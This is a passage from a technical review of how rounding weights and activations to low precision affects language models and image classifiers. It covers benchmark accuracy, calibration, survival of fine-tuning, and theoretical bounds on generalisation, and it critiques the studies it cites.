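A large reduction in divergence can therefore mean only a modest improvement in behaviour. Versions of Gemma 3 trained with rounding had 29% to 57% as much divergence as versions rounded after training, but 55% to 77% as many flips. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, is easier to interpret. The number of flips per unit of total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies.

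### Accuracy at 8 and 4 bits

In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024) ran more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models. Their 8-bit versions round both weights and activations (W8A8), while their 4-bit version rounds only the weights (W4A16). The table gives average scores on an easier and a harder set of benchmarks. Scores on the harder set are adjusted so that random guessing earns zero.

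| Model and benchmarks | Original | W8A8, floating-point | W8A8, integer | W4A16, integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, easier | 74.1 | 73.6 | 74.3 | 73.1 |
| 8B, harder | 27.6 | 27.9 | 28.0 | 26.5 |
| 70B, easier | 84.4 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 84.0 |
| 70B, harder | 41.7 | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.6 |
| 405B, easier | 86.8 | 86.9 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| 405B, harder | 48.7 | 48.7 | 47.9 | 48.2 |

No average fell by more than 1.2 points. Kurtić and colleagues call the floating-point 8-bit format essentially lossless and say that 4-bit weights rival the 8-bit integer format. They used GPTQ for both integer formats, so the 4-bit results do not measure the effect of rounding to nearest.

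Kübler and colleagues applied the paired test to rounded models from the same team. On Llama 3.1 8B, the 8-bit integer version lost 0.02 points, well within chance, while the 4-bit version lost 1.73 points and flipped 12.6% of answers. The 4-bit loss is small but real, at nearly eight standard errors. The 4-bit version of Mistral Small, a 24-billion-weight model, lost 0.87 points, also far beyond chance. Rounding to 8 bits can also reduce accuracy, as the 8-bit integer version of Llama 3.3 70B lost a statistically significant 0.61 points.

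The rounding method can decide whether a 4-bit format looks acceptable. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) tested floating-point formats with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. A 7-billion-weight openPangu model kept 95.4% of its original accuracy with rounding to nearest and 98.6% with an optimised method. On reasoning tasks, accuracy still fell by at least 3% with optimisation.

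### Where accuracy starts to collapse

*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) compared 13 formats on Llama 3.1 8B, using llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers. The formats store only the weights at low precision, though some of the program's routines also round activations to 8 bits during calculation. The bits per weight below are calculated from the file sizes, and the rise in loss is calculated from the published perplexities on Wikipedia text.

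| Format | Bits per weight | Rise in loss | GSM8K (school mathematics) | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 0 | 77.6 | 69.5 |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 | 0.001 | 77.5 | 69.4 |
| Q5_0 | 5.6 | 0.015 | 79.1 | 69.9 |
| Q4_K_S | 4.7 | 0.040 | 77.3 | 69.2 |
| Q4_0 | 4.6 | 0.056 | 75.7 | 68.0 |
| Q3_K_L | 4.3 | 0.065 | 74.1 | 68.8 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.6 | 0.202 | 68.3 | 65.5 |

The format names can be misleading, because the "3-bit" Q3_K_L uses 4.3 bits per weight. Reducing this to 3.6 bits triples the rise in loss and lowers the GSM8K score by another 5.8 points. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, the model in the smallest format scores only 0.6 points below the original.

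The 5-bit format scores 1.5 points higher than the original on GSM8K even though its loss is higher. This gain is only slightly larger than the standard error of a single score on that test, and Kurt warns against reading it as a real improvement.

Reasoning models write out long chains of working before answering, so an early error has more chances to spread. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested seven such models on mathematics, science and programming. The table shows how many points the average score changed for three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its answers), using the best of the rounding methods tried.

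| Model | W8A8 | W4A16 | W3A16 | W4A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | +1.0 | −1.4 | loss over 10 | loss over 10 |
| Qwen 14B | +1.0 | −1.6 | −2.8 | −4.5 |
| Qwen 32B | +0.6 | −0.8 | −3.2 | −2.3 |

The W8A8 and W4A4 versions also round the stored attention values for earlier tokens. Picking the best method after seeing the scores makes the results look somewhat better than a user should expect. For the 14-billion-weight model at 8 bits, the change in score ranged from a drop of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.0 across the three methods.

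Liu and colleagues conclude that rounding reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. The W4A4 version of the 32-billion-weight model lost 4.2 points on problems from a mathematics competition and nothing on GSM8K. But the competition set has only 120 problems, so 4.2 points is just five fewer correct answers. They also find that small models lose more accuracy at 3 bits, and those differences are much larger. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) supports this second finding. Rounding the weights of the 1.5-billion-weight model to 3 bits with AWQ cut its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 85.6% to 47.0%. The rounded model also wrote longer chains of reasoning, which offsets some of the time saved by rounding.

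Very small models can fail when their weights are rounded to 4 bits. In November 2026, *One Model, Two Precisions* reported results for a language model with 0.6 billion weights on four multiple-choice tests. The changed answers include changes from one wrong option to another.

| Weights | Accuracy | Answers that differ from the 8-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 49.5% | – |
| 6-bit (6.25 with scales) | 49.8% | 15.8% |
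| 4-bit | 36.8% | 50.6% |
| 3-bit | 24.6% | not given here |

The unrounded model scored 49.6%, and guessing would score about 25%. Rounding to 6 bits changes almost one answer in six, but this can't be seen from the accuracy alone.

Two-bit models usually need extra training or more elaborate grids. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) describes a method that rounds a model and then repairs it, keeping 90% of its average accuracy on question answering, a loss of about seven points. Older reports that 2-bit rounding destroys a model may therefore apply only to simpler methods, but even the repaired model is far worse than a good 4-bit version.

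A model can score higher on a particular task when its weights are rounded to fewer bits. *Compress and Forget* (2026) tested whether models could recall the right fact after reading similar, distracting ones. Phi-3.5-mini scored 57.2% before rounding, 53.0% at 8 bits and 59.5% at 4 bits, while Mistral 7B fell from 75.6% before rounding to 74.4% at 8 bits and 72.4% at 4 bits.

### Calibration, unfamiliar images and noise

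A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. If it gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 80 are right, its calibration error on those answers is 10 percentage points. Rounding can change calibration without changing any answers.

*Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* measured this in more than 700,000 test runs of ten models that classify images by matching them to captions. In one set of 20,160 runs with weights and activations at 8 bits, nearly 40% had a lower calibration error than the full-precision model, and 8.5% improved in both calibration and accuracy.

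The change in calibration error depended on both the rounding method and the original training data. Among the versions the researchers counted as successful, quantisation-aware training lowered the error by 5% on average. Post-training quantisation raised it by 49% for models trained on a large, noisy collection of web images. Rounding the part of the model that processes captions was especially harmful.

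The researchers then retuned one number that controls how confident each model is overall. This reduced the average calibration error of the fully rounded models to 1.1%, compared with 6.9% for the originals. But the originals kept the value from their first training, so the comparison does not separate the effect of rounding from that of retuning.

Rounding could also improve both accuracy on noisy images and out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising that an image belongs to none of the expected classes. But it made models less accurate on other unfamiliar images, such as sketches, and more reliant on misleading cues that happened to accompany a class in training. The paper attributes these effects to rounding errors, which obscure the weakest patterns in the weight matrices. Those patterns carry fine detail, so the model then depends more on coarse features. This can help or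 hurt, depending on whether the task needs the detail.

### Whether a small fine-tuning change survives

Fine-tuning often changes each weight by much less than one rounding step. Suppose it changes a weight by u, and the old and new values are both rounded to the nearest point on the same grid with step Δ. The rounded weight changes only if a boundary between two cells lies between the old and new values. If the old value is equally likely to be anywhere in its cell, as in the uniform noise model, this happens with probability |u|/Δ when |u| < Δ.

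A change of 0.0002 on a grid with a step of 0.01 alters 2% of the rounded weights. The other 98% stay the same as before fine-tuning. The weights that change move by a full step, 50 times the intended amount, so the average change is still 0.0002.

Whether the new behaviour survives rounding depends on how the weight changes combine. Suppose an output has 4,096 inputs, each equal to 1 or −1. If every change has the same sign as its input, fine-tuning shifts the output by 4,096 × 0.0002 = 0.82. After rounding, only about 82 weights move, but each moves by 0.01, so the output still shifts by about 0.82, give or take 0.09.

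If the signs of the changes are unrelated to the inputs, the intended shift is typically about 0.013. The 82 jumps produce a shift of about 0.09, seven times as large and mostly random. Rounding therefore erases fine-tuning much more easily when the fine-tuning works through many small, partly cancelling changes. Rounding to 4 bits can even undo unlearning, in which developers fine-tune a model to forget particular material.

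A finer grid preserves more of the individual weight changes. With 8 bits instead of 4 over the same range, the step falls from 0.01 to about 0.0006, and the same fine-tuning alters 32% of the rounded weights. These figures assume the grid stays fixed. With min–max scaling, fine-tuning the largest weight in a group changes the step size, which can move the rounded values of all the others.

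## Working out the effect on generalisation error

Accuracy tests compare a network with its rounded version on new data. The generalisation gap, which is test loss minus training loss, also depends on how much rounding raises the training loss. The second-order formula gives the change in both losses, so we can subtract the change in training loss from the change in test loss to get the change in the gap.

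### Rounding a finished network

In linear regression with half the mean squared error as the loss, independent rounding errors that average zero raise the test loss by Δ²/24 × tr(H) on average, where tr(H) is the sum of the inputs' mean squares over all possible data. The formula for training loss is the same, except that it uses the mean squares of the training inputs. If the training examples are a random sample, the two sums are equal on average. Rounding therefore raises training and test loss by the same expected amount, and the expected gap between them does not change.

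For any one training set, the traces differ slightly by chance. In the four-weight model with Gaussian inputs and 100 training examples, the training trace typically differs from 6.25 by about 0.6. This changes the gap by about 0.0016, a tenth of the predicted rise in either loss.

A single rounding can change the gap by more than this, because the weights that minimise the training loss are not quite the best for new data. Suppose the first weight is 0.83 after training but would ideally be 0.80, and the other three are already ideal. Rounding 0.83 to 0.75 moves it 0.08 from the training optimum but leaves it 0.05 from the ideal value. Rounding all four weights raises the training loss by 0.0186 and the test loss by only 0.0090, so the gap shrinks by 0.0096. If the ideal value were 0.86 instead, the gap would grow by 0.0096.

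In a deep network, the curvature of the loss also depends on how well the network fits each example, so the traces for training and test data can differ systematically. The expected change in the gap is then

Δ²/24 × [tr(H) on test data − tr(H) on training data]

with one such term for each step size. Suppose a layer with a step of 0.02 has a trace of 400 on the training data and 500 on the test data. Rounding raises the training loss by 0.0067 and the test loss by 0.0083, so the gap grows by 0.0017.

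The trace may be larger on test data than on training data. For a classifier with two classes, the curvature of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the output is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. This is 0.01 for p = 0.99 and 0.21 for p = 0.7. If a network assigns high probabilities to the correct classes of its training examples and lower ones on new examples, the curvature should therefore be smaller on the training examples, and mild rounding should widen the gap between test and training loss. But this argument covers only one part of the Hessian. The other part comes from the curvature of the network's output with respect to the weights and can have either sign.

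Very coarse rounding can close the gap between training and test loss by making the network useless. If a rounded classifier gives all 100 classes the same probability for every image, its loss is ln 100 ≈ 4.61 on both training and test images, so the gap is zero.

### Noise during training as a penalty

Rounding during training can also change which weights the training finds. AskariHemmat and colleagues model it as random noise e on the weights. To first order, the noise changes the network's output ŷ by eᵀ∇ŷ, where ∇ŷ lists how fast the output changes with each weight. For half the squared error, the average loss becomes

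L(w) + ½ E[(eᵀ∇ŷ)²] = L(w) + Δ²/24 × E‖∇ŷ‖²

The product of the noise and the original prediction error drops out because the noise averages to zero. The remaining term penalises networks whose outputs are sensitive to their weights. This is a form of regularisation, meaning any change to training that discourages fitting the training data too closely. Over a fixed range, removing one bit quadruples the penalty, so the researchers recommend tuning the bit width like any other regularisation setting.

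This derivation expands the output only to first order, so it omits a term proportional to Δ², which comes from multiplying the second-order change in the output by the prediction error. Including that term makes the penalty Δ²/24 × tr(H), the same formula as for a finished network.

In a linear model, the penalty from a fixed step size doesn't change which weights are best. The output's derivative with respect to each weight is the matching input, so the penalty is Δ²/24 times the sum of the inputs' mean squares. For the four-weight model, the noise raises the loss by 0.0163 whatever the weights are. Noise can act as a regulariser only if the curvature or the size of the noise depends on the weights.

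With min–max scaling, the size of the noise depends on the weights. The penalty is proportional to the square of the largest magnitude in the group, so it discourages outliers but doesn't depend on the other weights.

On a floating-point grid, the error variance is about s² times the squared weight, and the penalty in a linear model becomes

½ s² × Σ wₖ² E[xₖ²]

This resembles ridge regression, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. If the inputs are uncorrelated, every weight shrinks to 1/(1 + s²) of its former value, a reduction of 1.1% with one fraction bit. If they are correlated, the penalty mostly affects combinations of weights that the data determine poorly. For example, with two inputs of equal variance and a correlation of −0.8, the weights shrink by 0.6% in the direction that the data determine best and by 5.3% in the direction they determine worst.

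Ordinary quantisation-aware training may not apply this ridge-like penalty at all. In *LOTION*, Kwun, Morwani and colleagues (2025) prove that, for a quadratic loss, the gradient at stochastically rounded weights equals, on average, the gradient at the original weights. This holds for any rounding noise that averages zero, so it also covers floating-point noise. The straight-through estimator, which uses the gradient at the rounded weights to update the master copy, leaves out the effect that changing a weight has on the size of its noise. In a deep network, it can still respond to differences in curvature.

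### Stochastic rounding pulls weights towards the grid

LOTION takes the missing effect into account by minimising the average loss over all possible stochastic roundings. The error variance of a weight at fractional position p in its cell is p(1 − p)Δ², so the penalty is approximately

½ Σ Hₖₖ Δ² pₖ(1 − pₖ)

Each term is zero when the weight is on the grid and largest when it is halfway between two grid values. The penalty therefore pulls weights towards grid values. Kwun and colleagues describe it as ridge-like, although ridge regression pulls weights towards zero.

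For example, the first weight of the four-weight model is 0.83, so it rounds to 0.75 with probability 0.68 and to 1.00 with probability 0.32. Rounding to 0.75 adds 0.0128 to the loss and rounding to 1.00 adds 0.0578, for an average of 0.0272. As the weight moves from the lower grid value to the upper one, only the probabilities change, so the average added loss rises linearly from 0.0128 to 0.0578. Training therefore moves the weight down to 0.75, even though the unrounded loss is lowest at 0.83. Kwun and colleagues prove that the lowest possible average loss equals the lowest loss of any rounded network.

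For language models, they estimate the curvature from squared gradients and multiply the penalty by a tuned coefficient. The table gives the validation loss after rounding to nearest.

| Weights in the model | Bits | Ordinary training | Quantisation-aware training | LOTION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 4 | 3.864 | 3.315 | 3.276 |
| 150 million | 8 | 3.085 | 3.079 | 3.076 |
| 300 million | 4 | 3.606 | 3.223 | 3.103 |
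| 300 million | 8 | 2.999 | 2.997 | 2.991 |

LOTION gave the lowest loss in every row. The baselines may be weaker than necessary, because every run used one scale per weight matrix and no weight decay, which makes min–max grids sensitive to outliers.

A lower validation loss after rounding does not necessarily mean less overfitting. In a linear problem with 12,000 inputs, LOTION reached a 4-bit loss of 0.140, compared with 0.206 for rounding the known ideal weights to the nearest grid values. The ideal weights have no overfitting to remove, so LOTION must have found weights that suit the grid better. The language-model results do not include training losses, so we cannot use them to calculate the gap between training and validation loss.

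### Almost 2,000 image classifiers

AskariHemmat and colleagues tested whether training with rounding regularises real networks. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they chose three options for each of five settings: the optimiser, learning rate, weight decay, depth and width. This gives 243 combinations, which they trained at 32, 8, 4 and 2 bits for 300 passes through the data. Only the weights were low-precision, and each layer learned its own step size. From each run they kept the checkpoint with the lowest training loss. The averages for CIFAR-100 were:

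| Precision | Training loss | Test loss | Gap | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.207 | 1.687 | 1.48 | 95.3% | 63.5% |
| 8-bit | 0.211 | 1.685 | 1.47 | 95.2% | 63.4% |
| 4-bit | 0.271 | 1.648 | 1.38 | 93.5% | 63.2% |
| 2-bit | 0.676 | 1.537 | 0.86 | 81.2% | 62.1% |

At 2 bits the gap between test and training loss is 42% smaller than at full precision. About three-quarters of that reduction comes from a higher training loss, and the rest from a lower test loss. The lower test loss is what a regulariser should produce, but test accuracy fell by 1.4 points, and on CIFAR-10 the 2-bit networks had a higher test loss.

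Keeping the checkpoint with the lowest training loss favours the full-precision networks that fit the training data most closely. A third of the runs also had no weight decay. A full-precision network that stopped training earlier, or had stronger weight decay, might have matched the test loss of the 2-bit networks without losing accuracy. Separating the effect of rounding from that of a looser fit would require comparing networks with the same training loss. The researchers rejected an earlier method that stops every network at a fixed training loss, because low-precision networks may be unable to reach that loss and stopping early might keep networks from reaching flatter minima.

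The noise penalty also does not predict the size of the effect. On CIFAR-100, the training loss was 0.004 above the full-precision value at 8 bits, 0.064 at 4 bits and 0.469 at 2 bits. The gap therefore grew by a factor of about 16 from 8 to 4 bits and about 7 from 4 to 2 bits, whereas the penalty over a fixed range would grow by factors of 256 and 16. Training probably offset much of the damage by adapting the weights and step sizes.

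### Unequal training on ImageNet

The ImageNet results look better for low precision:

| Network and precision | Training loss | Test loss | Gap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 32-bit | 1.18 | 2.23 | 1.05 | 71.5% |
| ResNet-18, 8-bit | 1.28 | 2.10 | 0.82 | 73.3% |
| ResNet-18, 2-bit | 1.38 | 2.16 | 0.78 | 68.6% |
| Swin-T, 32-bit | 0.52 | 1.48 | 0.96 | 81.0% |
| Swin-T, 8-bit | 0.76 | 1.56 | 0.80 | 82.5% |
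| Swin-T, 2-bit | 0.94 | 1.84 | 0.89 | 77.7% |
| DeiT-T, 32-bit | 1.38 | 2.48 | 1.10 | 71.4% |
| DeiT-T, 8-bit | 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.98 | 75.5% |
| DeiT-T, 2-bit | 1.83 | 2.81 | 0.98 | 55.4% |

Extra training may explain the gains in accuracy at 8 bits. For their tests on distorted images, AskariHemmat and colleagues started the low-precision networks from downloaded full-precision ones that were already trained, then trained them for another 120 passes through the data. They do not give the set-up for the ImageNet results in the table, but it was probably similar. In the CIFAR experiments, where every network had the same amount of training, going from 32 to 8 bits changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Rounding to 8 bits therefore probably did not cause the gains of 1.8 points for ResNet-18 and 4.2 points for DeiT-T. Extra training could also explain why the low-precision ImageNet networks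 had smaller weights and flatter minima.

On ImageNet, full-precision ResNet-18 classifies 71.5% of the test photographs correctly and only 70.0% of the training photographs, yet its test loss is almost twice its training loss. The researchers may have calculated the two losses differently, which would make the gaps between them hard to interpret.

For the distorted images, the gap is the loss on distorted test images minus the loss on ordinary training images. With moderate random noise, the ResNet-18 gap was 3.44 at full precision, 2.52 at 8 bits, 2.80 at 4 bits and 3.66 at 2 bits. The 8- and 4-bit networks had smaller gaps for most kinds of distortion. The 2-bit MobileNetV2 usually did much worse than the full-precision version.

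A small gap can be misleading. On CIFAR-100, the 8-bit version of MobileNetV1 had a gap between 0.022 and 0.025 for all 15 distortions, while the full-precision gap ranged from 1.9 to 5.8. A working classifier should do worse on some distortions than on others. The study counts the 8-bit result as better generalisation, although a nearly constant gap is more like that of a network that gives almost the same output for every image.

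### A bound that rests on an approximation

AskariHemmat and colleagues also derive a bound on generalisation from the theorem behind sharpness-aware minimisation. With high probability over the choice of training data, the theorem gives

test loss at w ≤ highest training loss within distance ρ of w + h(‖w‖²/ρ²)

where h is an increasing function. The derivation has three steps:

1. They replace the ball of radius ρ with a box in which every weight can move by up to ρ. The box contains the ball, so its highest loss is at least as high and the inequality still holds.
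2. They replace the highest loss in the box with the training loss at the rounded weights, a single point in the box.
3. They move this loss to the left-hand side and set ρ = Δ/2.

The result is

test loss at w − training loss at w + e ≤ h(4‖w‖²/Δ²)

The right-hand side gets smaller as the grid gets coarser, but this doesn't show that coarse grids generalise better. The second step of the derivation replaces a maximum with a smaller quantity, and an upper bound can fail after such a change. In the model with two correlated weights, the worst point in the box raises the loss by 0.0641, while rounding to nearest raises it by 0.0306. The difference can be far greater in a large layer. The researchers present the second step as an approximation for very small ρ, but h is largest and the bound least useful when ρ is very small.

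The left-hand side subtracts the training loss of the rounded weights from the test loss of the original ones, so it is not the gap of either network. In the earlier example, where rounding shrank the gap from 0.30 to 0.20, the left-hand side is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15, which is smaller than either gap. If rounding ruined the network, the left-hand side would be negative and the inequality could hold trivially. The result is a reason to test whether rounding helps, but it does not prove that it does.

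### Images in unfamiliar styles

A network can have a small gap on data like its training set and still do badly on other data. To test this, Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers on images in some styles, such as photographs and cartoons, then continued training with both weights and activations rounded. They tested the classifiers on a style left out of training. The table shows accuracy, averaged over two runs, with LSQ, a standard rounding method that learns the step sizes.

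| Image collection and precision | Familiar styles | Unfamiliar style |
|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, original | 62.0% | 41.0% |
| DomainNet, 8-bit | 61.0% | 39.1% |
| DomainNet, 4-bit | 61.0% | 39.1% |
| PACS, original | 96.4% | 85.3% |
| PACS, 5-bit | 80.1% | 57.4% |
| PACS, 4-bit | 80.4% | 57.4% |
| OfficeHome, original | 78.4% | 60.3% |
| OfficeHome, 3-bit | 59.6% | 38.2% |

Accuracy fell more on the unfamiliar style in every case. A second training method gave the same pattern on the two collections where the researchers tried it.

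Rounding error alone explains these losses poorly. On DomainNet, the 8-bit networks lost as much as the 4-bit ones, although their rounding errors should be far smaller. On PACS, the 5-bit networks lost 16 points even on familiar styles. The additional training may have caused much of the loss, but the comparison includes no full-precision network with the same additional training. With Jiang and colleagues' own method, which also penalises sharpness, the 8-bit DomainNet network scored 63.4% on familiar styles and 41.3% on the unfamiliar one, both slightly above the original.

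### Risk bounds for linear regression

Theory can separate the effect of rounding from that of extra training, at least in linear regression. *Learning under Quantization for High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Zhang, Su and Zou, 2026) analyses quantisation-aware training with stochastic rounding. The final model is the average of the unrounded master copies of the weights over N updates. The paper bounds the model's excess risk, which is its test loss minus the lowest test loss a linear model can achieve. The bound does not involve the training loss, so it applies to generalisation error but not to the gap between test and training loss.

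The bound has three parts:

- The bias comes from starting at zero and stopping after N updates. Rounding the weights does not affect it, because the errors average zero.
- The approximation error comes from rounding the inputs. It is zero if the inputs are exact.
- The variance comes from randomness during training. Rounding the weights adds to it.

If only the weights are rounded, with a fixed step, the variance is at most a constant times

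[σ²/B + αS + αε tr(H)] × [k/N + Nγ² Σ λᵢ²] ÷ [1 − γα tr(H)]

In the first bracket, σ² is the variance of the noise in the targets, B is the number of examples per update, S is the mean square of the ideal prediction, and ε is the variance of each weight's rounding error. The constant α depends on the distribution of the inputs. In the second bracket, γ is the learning rate and the λᵢ are the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. k of these variances are at least 1/(Nγ), and the sum covers the rest. The final divisor must be positive, which limits the learning rate.

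The term ε tr(H) is the expected squared output error from the dot-product formula. It is not divided by B because all the examples in an update share the same rounded weights, so their errors average out over many updates but not within one. If λᵢ = 1/i², γ = 0.01 and N = 10,000, then k is 10 and the second bracket is about 0.0013, so only a small fraction of the rounding noise reaches the final model.

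This advantage applies to the unrounded master copy. Rounding the finished model's weights to the nearest representable values adds about Δ²/24 × tr(H) to its test loss, however many examples it was trained on.

For floating-point rounding of the weights, the bound has (1 + ε)S in place of S, no ε tr(H) term, and an extra factor of 1 + ε in the final divisor. Here ε is now the relative error variance. The paper's definition of floating-point error effectively multiplies all the weights by the same random factor, whereas real floating-point rounding gives each weight its own error.

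Zhang and colleagues conclude that floating-point formats handle high-dimensional data better than integer formats do. In their bounds, this advantage comes from how the inputs are rounded. Fixed-step rounding adds the same variance to every input direction, which can exceed the data's own variance in directions where that variance is small. If the inputs are exact, rounding the weights does not have this effect.

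Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, turn the analysis into a scaling law for a model with M weights and N training examples. If the input variances fall as i⁻ᵃ, with a greater than 1, the test loss is at most a constant times

σ² + 1/M_eff^(a−1) + 1/N_eff^((a−1)/a) + additive error

The terms represent noise in the targets, the limited size of the model, the limited amount of data, and a remaining error that more data cannot remove. M_eff and N_eff are the effective model size and the effective amount of data. Setting every error except the weights' to zero leaves M_eff = M and no additive error, for both integer and floating-point formats. The only change is

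N_eff = N × (1 + ε)^(−a/(a−1))

For ε = 0.01, this is a loss of 2% of the data if a = 2 and 3% if a = 1.5. The paper also proves lower bounds with a similar reduction in N_eff. But both sets of bounds leave out constant factors, so they cannot establish a difference of a few per cent.

The paper links its result for fixed steps to the finding by Kumar and colleagues that integer training reduces a model's effective size. In the paper's theory, that reduction comes from rounding the inputs and the features calculated from them, so the theory does not explain a loss of capacity from rounding only the weights. The experiments supporting the scaling law used an error variance of 10⁻⁸ for fixed steps. This corresponds to about 13 bits by the conversion in Zhang and colleagues' earlier paper on risk bounds, so these experiments do not test 4-bit training.

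### Counting the networks that a grid allows

A different argument for low precision is that a coarse grid allows fewer networks, so it is less likely that one of them fits the training data by chance. With N weights of b bits each and a fixed grid, there are at most 2^(bN) different networks.

For one network chosen before seeing the data, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the error rate on n random training examples can fall below the true error rate. The probability of a shortfall greater than t is at most exp(−2nt²). Multiplying by the number of networks covers all of them at once, including the one that training selects. Setting the result equal to a small probability δ and solving for t gives

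test error rate − training error rate ≤ √[(bN ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n]

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is:

| Weights | Bits per weight | Bound on the gap in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 0.47 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 5.3 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound for a million weights is vacuous. At 4 bits per weight, the bound falls below 1 only for networks with fewer than about 36,000 weights. The bit width is under a square root, so going from 32 bits to 4 divides the bound by only 2.8. If training chooses the scales, the bits used to store them must be included too.

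The bound limits only the gap between training and test error, so a coarse grid can still raise the test error by increasing the training error. It applies to every network on the grid, however well or badly it was trained.

A network with a million weights can get a useful bound if we can describe it in far fewer bits than its weights take to store. Suppose we fix a code in advance that gives some networks shorter descriptions than others, and in which no description is the start of another. The length of the chosen network's description then replaces bN in the formula. The description of a million-weight network would have to fit into 4,000 bits to bring the bound down to 0.17.

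### Description length and the local learning coefficient

The shortest useful description depends on how precisely the weights must be specified. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, study this using the volume of weight settings around a trained network that give a loss within ε of the trained network's loss. As ε shrinks, this volume falls roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient.

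If a loss curves upwards in all d directions, λ is d/2. With two weights and the loss w₁² + w₂², the region where the loss is within ε of its minimum is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁² alone, the second weight doesn't affect the loss, and the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. Networks have many redundant directions like this, so λ can be much smaller than half the number of weights.

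To connect λ to rounding, the researchers compare this volume with the volume of one grid cell. If the two are equal, the number of bits per weight is approximately

(λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

When λ = d/2, each extra bit cuts the rise in loss by a factor of four, as in the trace formula. When λ is smaller, fewer bits are enough to meet the same tolerance.

But equal volumes do not guarantee that the cell fits inside the region. For example, if the loss is w₁², the tolerance is 0.0001 and the free weight w₂ ranges from 0 to 1, the region is a strip 0.02 wide. Its area is 0.02, the same as that of a square cell with sides of 0.14. Rounding w₁ with a step of 0.14 can move it by 0.07, which raises the loss by 0.005, or 50 times the tolerance. A code could avoid this problem by using all its bits for w₁, but a grid with the same step for every weight can't.

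Urdshals and colleagues tested the relationship on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each checkpoint, they estimated λ by sampling weights around the trained ones. They looked for the coarsest uniform grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5, choosing the clipping range that gave the lowest loss. Over much of training, checkpoints with a larger λ needed finer grids. The researchers left some checkpoints out of their straight-line fits. Among the rest, λ accounted for at least 98% of the variance in grid size (R² ≥ 0.98).

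These fits use the number of grid levels, although the paper's introduction describes a relationship with the number of bits. In the theory, the number of bits is proportional to λ, so the number of levels grows exponentially with λ. An exponential curve can look almost straight over a narrow range, so the result is compatible with the theory but does not confirm its formula.

The tolerance of 0.5 is also large for a theory about small changes in loss, since a rise of 0.5 multiplies perplexity by 1.65. Putting ε = 0.5 into the formula gives λ/d bits per weight, which is at most half a bit, so the constants that the formula leaves out must matter a great deal at this tolerance. Urdshals and colleagues also tried other tolerances and found similar curves.

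Both λ and the required number of levels rise during training, so they could correlate strongly even without a direct link. Plotting the number of levels against the training step gives similar curves. A stronger test would compare checkpoints with the same amount of training and similar losses but different values of λ. The straight-line fits also depend on the choice of range and were worse with min–max ranges.

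The paper connects λ to generalisation through a result from Bayesian learning, which averages predictions over many settings of the weights. With n training examples, the leading term of the excess test loss is λ/n. The Pythia experiments measured tolerance to rounding, not the generalisation gap, so they do not test this prediction. Even if the prediction holds for ordinary training, tolerance to a coarse grid would indicate that training had already produced a simple solution, and rounding the weights afterwards would not make that solution simpler.
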